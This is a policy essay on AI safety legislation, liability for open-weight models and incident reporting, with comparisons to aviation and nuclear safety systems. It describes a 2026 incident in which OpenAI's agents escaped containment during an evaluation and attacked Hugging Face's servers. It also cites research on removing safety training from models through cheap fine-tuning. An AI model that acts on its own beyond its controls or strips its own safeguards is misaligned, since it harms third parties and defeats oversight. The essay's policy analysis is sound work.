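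He is probably right about reporting. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" through, among other things, a model acting on its own or a critical failure of controls, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI's agents acted on their own and its controls failed, so the company could have disputed only whether the episode raised the risk of a critical harm. That argument would have been harder to win than the one SB 53 allows.

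It is much less clear whether the bill would have prevented the attack. Its ban on using dangerous models exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was running an evaluation. The shutdown requirement had no such exemption. OpenAI took three days after confirming the attack to shut down its research models, and it missed a copy. If the law had required OpenAI since 2025 to be able to stop its models promptly, it might have shut them down faster, but the damage had already been done.

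Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. On 18 September the governor ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna argued that the federal government was the better regulator. San Francisco elected Wiener to the House in November.

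It was accurate to call the danger "hypothetical" in 2024, since no AI system had yet done anything like this, but it was a mistake to treat that as a reason to wait. A law passed that year would have left time for audits and shutdown plans before they were needed.

### Duties that are hard to measure

SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care" against "unreasonable risk", and its critics said nobody could know in advance what that meant. If a company's testers had put the chance of a critical harm at one in 10,000, neither the company nor the attorney general could have determined from the bill whether that was low enough. The members of Congress who wrote to Newsom added that the science of testing these models was too young to support such duties. In his message, Newsom also asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

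Supporters answer that doctors, drivers and builders have always had a duty of reasonable care. SB 1047 also listed what a court should consider, including how good the company's safety protocol was, whether the company followed it, and how it compared with other developers' protocols. American courts seldom strike down business regulations for vagueness when the penalty is only money. Exact definitions also have a drawback, since SB 53's did not cover the July attack.

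Vague wording in a law can also benefit the companies. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at LawAI, points out that Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. Bullock proposes that the Commerce Department write detailed rules on the minimum quality of such documents. This is a fair answer to the complaint about vagueness, because an agency can publish a measurable standard and revise it each year. But it would give a regulator more power, which many of the companies that complain about vagueness also oppose.

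### Trade secrets and security weaknesses

Developers also worry about what they would have to disclose. A report on a failed safeguard could show competitors how the company trains its models, or show attackers how to break in. The government may not be able to keep the reports secure. Senator Hawley's list of recent targets of rogue agents included the Commerce Department, which would receive the reports under several of the federal bills.

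Legislators have mostly accepted this argument. SB 1047 let companies remove trade secrets and security details from what they published, though the attorney general could see the full text, and SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court allowed the government to demand trade secrets but held that it may owe a company compensation if it promises to keep them confidential and then discloses them. The company had no such claim over data it submitted knowing that officials might release them.

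The objection is therefore a good argument against publishing everything, but a weak one against confidential reports. The investigation of the July attack shows the risk of letting a company decide what is too sensitive to share. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the incident, but Mission Local reports that the company limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. These limits went beyond protecting trade secrets and kept the investigators from the questions that mattered most in deciding whether OpenAI had been careless.

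### Compelled speech

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, basing its challenge on the First Amendment and trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued.

Courts are lenient toward laws that require a business to disclose plain facts about what it sells. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee" terms to mention that clients who lost might still owe costs. The Court's test covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information.

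California lost two cases in 2024 because its laws required more than that. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they defined and policed hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The judges thought the state was forcing companies to take positions on contested political questions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of children seeing harmful material on their sites and plan to reduce it. Those assessments were confidential, so confidentiality alone does not make a reporting requirement constitutional.

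A year later the Ninth Circuit ruled the other way. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), it upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report large price increases to the state and explain them. It also rejected the industry's general claim that the law took its trade secrets without compensation.

An incident report is mostly a short account of facts, so it is much more like Oregon's price report than a statement about hate speech. The safety frameworks are more open to legal challenge. SB 53 makes a company explain how it judges the risk of catastrophe, which is partly a matter of opinion and has become a political issue. But the company is describing the dangers of its own product, whereas the main problem in both 2024 cases was that companies had to judge what other people may say. A legislature could reduce the legal risk further by asking what tests the company ran and what they found.

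### State laws and preemption

In August 2024 OpenAI told Wiener that the country needed federal AI policy rather than a "patchwork of state laws". Companies have made the same case to Congress since. Each state could set its own deadlines, definitions and audit requirements, and a model available nationwide would have to comply with all of them.

State laws differ little so far. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the New York and Illinois laws as substantially identical to California's. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor can satisfy most of what the three laws require. It would face serious difficulty only if states made incompatible demands, for instance if one required it to publish information that another required it to keep confidential.

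A better argument for federal law is that states cannot regulate AI developers well. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency clear power to set rules for the auditors. Because developers choose and pay the auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete to give developers the least trouble. The Commerce Department could license auditors and revoke the licences of bad ones. Bullock would therefore accept Congress replacing the state laws on catastrophic risk if the federal duties were at least as strong.

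The industry's allies have usually asked for more than that. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with almost nothing to replace them, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 offered substantial federal duties in return for a three-year preemption of any state law "specifically regulating" the development of a model. No earlier preemption law used that phrase, so nobody could say exactly which state laws would survive. Bullock thought the preemption clause made the draft worse than no bill.

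The draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including training and evaluation. The clause would therefore have blocked a new state law on containing models during evaluations, which is when OpenAI's models escaped. It would have left general laws in force, such as those California is using to sue OpenAI.

The demand for preemption has been losing ground. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause was narrower when its sponsors introduced the bill in July, and by December none of the three leading federal proposals would have overridden stronger state laws. Wiener, who opposes broad preemption, wants states to keep testing policies, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). The other side's reason for still considering preemption is that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law that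 does not also limit regulation by the states or the federal government, according to Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team.

### Competition with China

OpenAI argued to the White House in March 2025 that a large number of state rules could slow American companies and help China catch up. On this view, if someone is going to build the most capable models anyway, Americans are safer if American companies do it first.

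The objection that regulation would make a country lose a technological race to a rival is stronger against some rules than others. Filing an incident report takes a few people a few days, which will not make companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing fall behind. Requiring companies to protect model weights from theft makes it harder for a rival country to copy them. The objection is stronger against requiring government approval for each model, because a slow regulator could delay a release for months. Whether liability slows research is a separate question with its own evidence.

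China also regulates its AI companies. Since 2023 it has made firms that offer chatbots to the public undergo security assessments and register their models, mainly to control political content. Since November 2025 it has required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, much sooner than any of the American AI laws require. These rules have different aims from the American laws, but they make it hard to argue that a 72-hour reporting deadline would be a decisive handicap.

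The most disruptive American intervention so far came through export controls, not a safety law. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used them to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock says the government was caught by surprise, used powers not designed for AI, and gave Anthropic no due process. A company that fears such orders has a reason to want a law specifying when and how the government may stop a model.

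### Anthropic's draft bill

By the autumn of 2026 the industry had no common position. OpenAI had fought SB 53 and then asked California to strengthen it. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Newsroom America reports that Public First Action, which receives substantial funding from Anthropic, gave Wiener's campaign more than $3 million. A rival group, funded partly by OpenAI president Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act.

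It was therefore a surprise when Politico published a confidential draft bill on 16 October that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the draft. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department and possibly paid by the developer, would assess frontier models. An evaluator that found a catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal court in Washington to block the model. The judge could block it only if it was capable of causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.

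The comparison that hurt Anthropic was with the FRONTIER Act, which dated from July, when AI safety mattered much less in Washington.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate a model | Anyone who registers and certifies their own fitness | Bodies licensed by the government |
| Who can stop a dangerous model | A federal judge, if Commerce proves its case | Commerce, by emergency order |
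| State laws on frontier AI | Displaced; states and their courts also could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Displaced |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out critics' objections to Anthropic's draft bill. The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, noted that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. He thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim did think the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures,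 and AI that automates AI research.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cimino's reply at length. Cimino said that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", that the draft left state liability law in place, and that its harm threshold came straight from California law. Cimino also said that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model because that power is substantial, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. Anthropic promised to revise the preemption clause to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down.

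This defence is partly sound, because the events of June made the fear of arbitrary orders reasonable. But Cimino compared the blocking power to the law on workplace safety, and that comparison supports the critics. An inspector who finds workers in imminent danger does have to go to court, but the judge can immediately issue an order lasting up to five days, before hearing from the employer. Mowshowitz, who writes widely read commentary on AI, argues that the government should likewise stop the model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with AI cannot be undone. An emergency order could stop the model at once and lapse within days unless a judge confirmed it, which would still protect the company from a vindictive official.

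Cimino also said the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. That is hard to reconcile with TechSpot's report that no other department could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. If Anthropic meant to preserve those powers, it will need to say so in the revised text.

### Safe harbours

Some proposals offer developers a safe harbour instead of imposing new burdens. It protects a developer from some lawsuits if it meets conditions set in advance. Those conditions would also address the complaint that nobody knows what reasonable care requires.

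Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the best-known federal version, the RISE Act, in June 2025. It covers AI tools that professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use to serve clients. The developer would have to publish, and keep up to date, a description of the model's abilities and known weaknesses and the instructions that shape its behaviour. In return, clients could not sue the developer over the model's errors unless the developer had been reckless or dishonest. If a hospital's AI tool misread a scan, the patient could still sue the doctor who relied on it.

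The bill would give the public information that helps professionals judge when to trust a tool, but it would remove the claim against the company best able to fix that tool. A patient might be owed nothing by anyone if the doctor had behaved reasonably. The bill would have made no difference to Hugging Face, because it was not the client of a professional using OpenAI's models.

An Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, went much further. It would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

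This is a poor bargain. The largest developers already have to publish such documents under SB 53, so the public would gain little. And because the protection starts at $1 billion, a careless developer could owe the full cost of a $900 million accident but nothing for one twice as large. The developer in the earlier example has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion loss. Without the safe harbour, it expects to pay $100 million a year if it skips a $40 million containment system. With the safe harbour, it expects to pay nothing unless a court would call skipping the system reckless.

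California's SB 813, from 2025, would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if they earned a certificate from a private safety body approved by the state. Certification is a more valuable requirement than publication, and it could work if the certifiers were strict. But if developers could choose among them, the certifiers would have the same reason to be lenient as Illinois's auditors.

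Legislators could also offer developers more limited protection from liability in return for meeting safety requirements. Connecticut has done this for data breaches since 2021. A business that followed a recognised cybersecurity standard is exempt from punitive damages but must still compensate the people it harmed. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer in OpenAI's position could earn that exemption by passing audits and reporting its near-misses, but Hugging Face could still claim the cost of rebuilding its servers.

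## The objections of open-source developers

Developers who publish their models' weights (the trained parameters) object that some of these laws would be impossible for them to obey. Anyone can download the weights, run the model and change it. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps the weights of its main products on its own servers and lets customers send requests to the models. People often call open-weight models open source, though many of their developers keep the training data and code private.

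### What a developer gives up

Suppose a firm of 15 people downloads a large open-weight model, spends $100,000 retraining it to manage clients' computer networks, and sells the resulting agent as a service. The agent strays from a client's network into the servers of an accountancy practice that has never dealt with the firm, and deletes records that cost $3 million to rebuild.

The model's original developer would probably know nothing about it. When a company hosts a model, every request passes through its computers, so it can keep a log, filter out dangerous requests and close a customer's account. But the small firm's requests never leave its own machines. Even if the developer took the file off its website, the downloaded copies would still work.

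The developer cannot stop people from retraining the model either, and retraining can remove its safeguards. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained Meta's open chat models on a single graphics processor for less than $200. The largest model then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests.

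A developer can meet a duty to be able to shut a model down only if it knows where the copies are. OpenAI overlooked one copy on its own computers in July, and an open-weight model may have thousands of copies on computers its developer doesn't know about. OpenAI's proposal that companies monitor models during training and evaluation would work just as well for open models, because those stages come before release, but it would be impossible for developers to monitor later use.

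Most reporting deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident, so they never start if the developer does not hear about it. The definitions of an incident also suit published models poorly. California's SB 53 includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, but nobody needs permission to open weights that the developer has published. The FRONTIER Act's July text could cover too much, because it does not define "loss of control" and a developer that publishes weights gives up control of them. A court would probably decide that Congress meant accidents, but a cautious developer would want the bill to say so.

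Liability for later uses causes the most serious dispute, because the developer could owe money for what people do with copies it cannot see.

### Why they say release would stop

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, objected in *Fortune* in August 2024 that SB 1047 would hold the original developer responsible when someone else misused a model, although no developer can predict every use. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, argued in his newsletter *The Batch* that safety is a property of applications, not of the technology inside them. He wrote that nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its electric motor.

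Ng's comparison of a model to a blender's motor works well for a model that someone builds into a fraud scheme, but less well for agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. Part of the danger in that attack came from how the models behaved, and a motor can't act outside the blender it is built into.

The financial argument is stronger. Suppose 1,000 firms retrain a model, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a $3 million accident. The expected damage is $3 million a year. A company that hosted the model could cover this by adding $3,000 to each firm's yearly bill. An open-weight developer doesn't bill these firms, and it cannot tell whether 1,000 or 100,000 of them have retrained its model, so the expected damage could be $3 million or $300 million. An insurer would have the same difficulty estimating the damage. It might still sell a policy with a low cap, so "uninsurable" is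 too strong, but the developer would have to pay for any damage above the cap.

A developer that earns little or nothing from a release can avoid these legal duties by keeping the weights private. Open-source advocates say that other people would then bear most of the loss. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally. Small firms can adapt an open model without a large company's permission and rely on keeping it. When the export-control order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, businesses that had built on the model lost access. No government or supplier could withdraw a model that a firm had already downloaded. This benefits the firm, but it is also why regulators worry.

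Advocates also fear that power would become concentrated in a few companies. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued this in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). In July 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, organised an open letter defending open weights while the Trump administration was considering restrictions. Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, reports that most of the industry backed it. OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed their absence, and Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign.

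The letter was about a possible ban, and a company can oppose a ban while accepting liability. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since firms that run their own models need chips. Developers may stop publishing their best models for reasons unrelated to the law. In July 2025, a year after his essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

### The open model in the July investigation

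The advocates' best recent example comes from Hugging Face's response to the attack. Its staff had to reconstruct many thousands of actions from their logs, and they first tried to do this with leading commercial models. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

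Hugging Face then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own servers. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face was already containing and reconstructing the attack "with their own open source models" when OpenAI's teams contacted it. Hugging Face complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while its own defenders were.

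Willison, a software developer, calls this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. It is a good case, but only one, and it comes from a company whose business depends on open models. Commercial providers could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance to use models without the usual filters. After the attack, OpenAI invited Hugging Face to join its private programme for evaluating models. But a company under attack needs help within hours, and it may not want to depend on a supplier's approval. The July attack came from one of the leading suppliers, though nobody knew this at the time.

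The same investigation also supports the other side of the argument. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model. The second guess was wrong but reasonable, because an open model that will analyse attack commands for a defender will also help an attacker write them.

A US liability law would probably not have deprived Hugging Face of GLM-5.2, because the model's developer is in China, where a US court would struggle to collect damages. But it might have left the company with fewer American models to choose from. Scott Wiener told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", with countless open models, many from overseas, already available to download. For open-source developers, that is a reason not to burden American releases. Wiener's own point was that nobody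 fully understands how these models behave or what risks they pose.

### Release as a choice

Supporters of liability reply that open-weight developers choose to give up control when they publish a model. They add that, since at least 2023, developers have had access to published research showing that anyone with a few hundred dollars can remove a model's safeguards.

Supporters of liability and open-source developers disagree about how the earlier example of the tiger, whose keeper must pay if it mauls someone, applies to publishing weights. Supporters compare publishing to opening the cage, while the developers compare it to giving the tiger to a zoo. A person who does that is not usually liable for what the tiger does there, because the zoo is now its keeper. The small firm in the other example did choose the agent's job, retrain it and connect it to a client's network.

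A firm that retrains a model may not know how dangerous the result is. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, found that retraining on ordinary, harmless data could also weaken a model's safeguards, though less than deliberate attempts did. A firm that wanted only a better network assistant could therefore end up with a less safe one and not notice. The original developer is better placed to discover this problem and warn people.

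Developers can do a fair amount before release. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers retrained the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, to see what a hostile user could achieve. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data of small models. Those models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts. This precaution still works after release because the model has no hidden knowledge for retraining to restore. It would probably work less well against hacking, since a model that writes good software has learned much of what it needs to attack software.

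These precautions suggest a rule that open-source developers could accept, under which a court would judge the care they took up to release. A developer that had tested for hostile retraining and acted on the results would owe nothing for later accidents, so it would not need to know how many copies existed. This answers most of the objection about pricing. Disputes about how much testing was enough would remain, as they do for any company under negligence law.

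It does not answer the other reply, that the victim's loss is the same whoever trained the model and whatever they charged for it. Suppose the small firm has $400,000 in cash and insurance. If the original developer was careful and owes nothing, the accountancy practice bears the other $2.6 million. The licence does not change this. GLM-5.2 comes with the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets anyone use and modify the software and disclaims liability for the results. Such a disclaimer can bind the firm that accepted it, but not the accountancy practice, which never agreed to it.

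A model bill on strict liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026) prioritizes victims, but applies only after a catastrophe. It would make every frontier developer in the chain that produced the AI model jointly and severally liable, without any proof of a defect. Its summary states that "open-weight releases carry responsibility" and that a company could never use the model's having acted on its own as a defense. The $3 million loss is almost certainly too small for this bill. The Future of Life Institute's separate product liability bill is more relevant to the example because it has an exception for substantially altered models. To qualify, the alteration must be material, for instance a change to the model's capabilities. The firm's retraining might or might not meet that test, so liability for the $3 million could depend on a dispute between expert witnesses.

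### Would the SAFE AI Act end open release?

The same dispute reached Congress in December 2026 over the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Critics object that the act would end open-weight release, but the provisions Hashim and colleagues describe do not ban publishing weights. They apply the phrase "full-on licensing regime" only to Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act.

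But a law can make open release impossible without banning it. Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting something like this, in an article whose title says the company opposes a ban on open-weight models but "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". Two parts of the SAFE draft could make open release impossible, depending on the details.

Open-source developers object to the requirement that models meet government safety standards. No open-weight model could meet a standard that required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model or monitor how people used it. Some could meet a standard based on how a model performs in tests, including tests after hostile retraining. Officials would write the standards after the bill became law, so both critics and sponsors are partly guessing about what they would require.

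The other is liability for unintended actions that developers' models take against third parties. Its reach depends on whether a copy that somebody else has retrained still counts as the developer's model. If it does, the original developer would owe the accountancy practice $3 million and face the open-ended costs that advocates say would stop developers from releasing models. If any retraining ended the developer's responsibility, a company with a risky model could reduce its liability by giving the model away. A sensible definition would have to fall between the two, perhaps keeping the original developer liable for dangers that its own tests should have revealed.

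The power to block a release would also affect open models more than hosted ones. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, the commerce secretary can order the company to switch it off. An order about a published model would not disable copies that others had downloaded, so an official with doubts has to act before release. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the emergency power is for "a serious and immediate danger", which may be hard to show for a model that becomes dangerous only after someone retrains it. Representative Don Beyer, another sponsor, said in November that the sponsors were still seeking comments on the text, so they have time to settle these points.

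### Exemptions and cut-offs

Legislators have drafted several compromises for open models and the people who modify them, but none would let the accountancy practice recover its money. The table assumes the downloaded model is large enough for the relevant law to cover it.

| Law | Original developer | Small firm that retrained the model | Accountancy practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Reasonable care against critical harm, including from modified copies | No duties | No claim under the bill |
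| California SB 53 | Framework and reporting duties | Probably none | No claim under the law |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Exempt if the release was non-commercial | Liable for a defective product | No claim, because it is a business |
| EU AI Act | Full duties if the model poses systemic risk | No duties as a model provider | No claim under the Act |

SB 1047 was amended several times to meet open-source objections. In the final text, the shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to retrain a covered model did not count as a developer, and the small firm's $100,000 is well below that threshold. The bill was meant to keep the original developer responsible for copies modified at low cost, but only for taking reasonable care against critical harm, and a $3 million loss is far too small to qualify as critical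 harm.

This was a reasonable way to protect small firms, but the bill's other cut-off, a training cost of more than $100 million for the original model, left a large gap. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its open-weight V3 model had cost about $5.6 million. If the small firm had started from a model like that, nobody in the chain would have had any duties under the bill.

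SB 53 has no special rule for open models, and it is unclear whether the law covers a small firm that retrains an open frontier model. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack counts the computing power used in the original training run together with that used in any later retraining by a developer. The small firm's version is therefore probably a frontier model too. The firm itself is probably not a frontier developer, because it used so little computing power, but the wording is open to dispute. If the law did cover the firm, the firm would have to report critical safety incidents, though the state could not fine so small a firm for failing to do so.

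The EU's Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that posts a model's weights for other researchers is exempt, but a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services may not be. Courts will have to decide which releases count as commercial. The small firm sells its agent, so it counts as the manufacturer and is liable for defects in the free software it built on as well as in its own work. If the agent had deleted a private person's family records, that person could claim compensation from the firm.

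This protects the volunteer well and puts the cost on the business that earns money from the product. It also means that a small firm can be liable for flaws in a model it had no practical way to inspect.

The AI Act exempts developers of open general-purpose models from only some of its duties. They do not have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must give to regulators and to businesses that use their models, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of the largest open models therefore have the same duties as OpenAI to reduce risks and report serious incidents, including the duties that are hardest to perform after release.

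In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines that set a cut-off for businesses that modify a model. A business generally becomes the provider of a new model only if its retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the business would have to use more than 10^25, and $100,000 buys at most a few per cent of that. The cut-off spares thousands of small firms from paperwork meant for large developers. But it measures how much a firm has changed a model by the computing power used, and Lermen and colleagues removed a model's safeguards for less than $200.

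## Does compulsory reporting make a technology safer?

Supporters of compulsory reporting for AI often point to other dangerous technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes researchers who study how the aviation and nuclear power industries report and investigate failures, to design a similar system for AI. Both industries became much safer after governments began to require reports. But the industries also got better machines, better training and stricter inspections over the same years, so the fall in accidents doesn't show how much the reports contributed.

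The number of reports isn't enough to tell us either whether compulsory reporting makes a technology safer, because a rising count may mean that there are more accidents or that people are more willing to admit to them. The five American systems below also differ in what they collect and who follows it up.

| System | What triggers a report | First deadline | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation accidents | Death, serious injury, major damage and some listed dangers | Immediately | A board independent of the regulator |
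| Nuclear event notifications | Emergencies, shutdowns, failures of safety equipment | 1 to 8 hours for the most urgent events | The regulator and the plant's owner |
| Automated-vehicle crashes (rules of June 2025) | Crashes involving, for example, a death, a hospital visit or an airbag | 5 days | The regulator, in selected cases |
| Medical devices | Death, serious injury, or a fault likely to cause them | Usually 30 days for manufacturers | Mostly the manufacturer |
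| Data breaches | Exposure of certain personal data | Often 45 to 90 days, or "without unreasonable delay" | Often nobody outside the company |

### Aviation

American aviation has two reporting systems. Under the compulsory one, an airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of an accident. The board works out the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't punish anyone or write rules. Those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose own mistakes may have contributed to a crash.

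The second system is voluntary and covers events that nearly became accidents. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's history of the system, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had no way to share its crew's experience with TWA.

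The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power over pilots, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in 1976, and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how it operates. A pilot, mechanic or controller sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries the person's name, keeps no copy of it, and removes other identifying details. It then publishes findings and warns the FAA of urgent hazards. The FAA may not ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone.

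If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

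These conditions reward people for reporting honest mistakes but don't protect reckless ones. NASA passes on reports of accidents and crimes with the names attached. It also bars its analysts from working for the FAA or an airline while they work for it, to avoid conflicts of interest.

Reports filed with ASRS grew from about 3,000 a year to 32,000, mostly from pilots, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). That is good evidence that pilots trusted the system, but its effect on accidents is much harder to measure. After the TWA crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground, and those devices prevented many similar crashes. Because ASRS opened to every American airline at once, researchers have no similar airlines without it for comparison.

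### Nuclear power

Two incidents at nuclear plants resembled the two flights. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who had misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators made the same mistake, and about half the reactor's core melted.

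Unlike United's near miss, the Ohio event was reported to the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Engineers at the company that built both reactors also wrote memos about the danger, but nobody warned the operators in Pennsylvania. Afterwards, the NRC and the industry put much more effort into analysing reports. Plant owners founded an institute to share lessons with each other, and the NRC began to estimate how likely each serious event had been to damage a reactor core. An event now counts as a precursor if that probability was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

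Nuclear plants must also send a written report on many events within 60 days, giving the cause and what they have done about it. California's SB 53 doesn't require AI developers to report either. An AI regulator couldn't yet score incidents as the NRC does, because nobody has a reliable model of how an escaped agent leads to a disaster.

Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply after the mid-1980s. Operators also had better simulators and regular inspections by their peers in those years, so it is unknown how much reporting contributed. The system still depended on companies being honest. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant's operator later admitted that it had given the NRC false information about its inspections, and agreed to pay $28 million.

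### Automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report certain crashes of driverless cars and of cars with advanced driver assistance, if the system had been on within 30 seconds of the crash. The order is probably the closest precedent for AI reporting rules, because it applies to a small group of companies that often change their software.

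By May 2022 carmakers had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, and 273 of them involved Teslas. NHTSA warned people not to rank companies by these figures. Tesla's cars send the company data automatically, while some competitors learned of a crash only if a customer complained. Tesla missed many crashes too. NHTSA found in 2024 that the company mostly received data when an airbag or similar device went off, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes. The order also did not require companies to report how many miles their customers had driven with the system on, so nobody could calculate crash rates from the reports alone.

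AI regulators would have trouble comparing developers by the number of incidents they report. A developer that reads its logs closely will report more incidents than one that doesn't, and 10 escapes in 1,000 test runs is a rate 1,000 times higher than 10 in a million. When Anthropic searched its own test runs, it took the unusual step of reporting both the number of incidents and the number of runs.

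NHTSA used crash reports to choose what to investigate, and some investigations led companies to recall and change their software. The agency could also punish companies for misleading reports. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine.

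The Trump administration relaxed NHTSA's crash-reporting order in June 2025. Companies got five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a car needed towing, or minor driverless crashes that caused less than $1,000 of damage. Regulators could loosen an AI reporting law in the same way once they knew which reports were useful. The order provides little evidence on whether crashes fell, because NHTSA had no comparable figures from before 2021.

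### Medical devices

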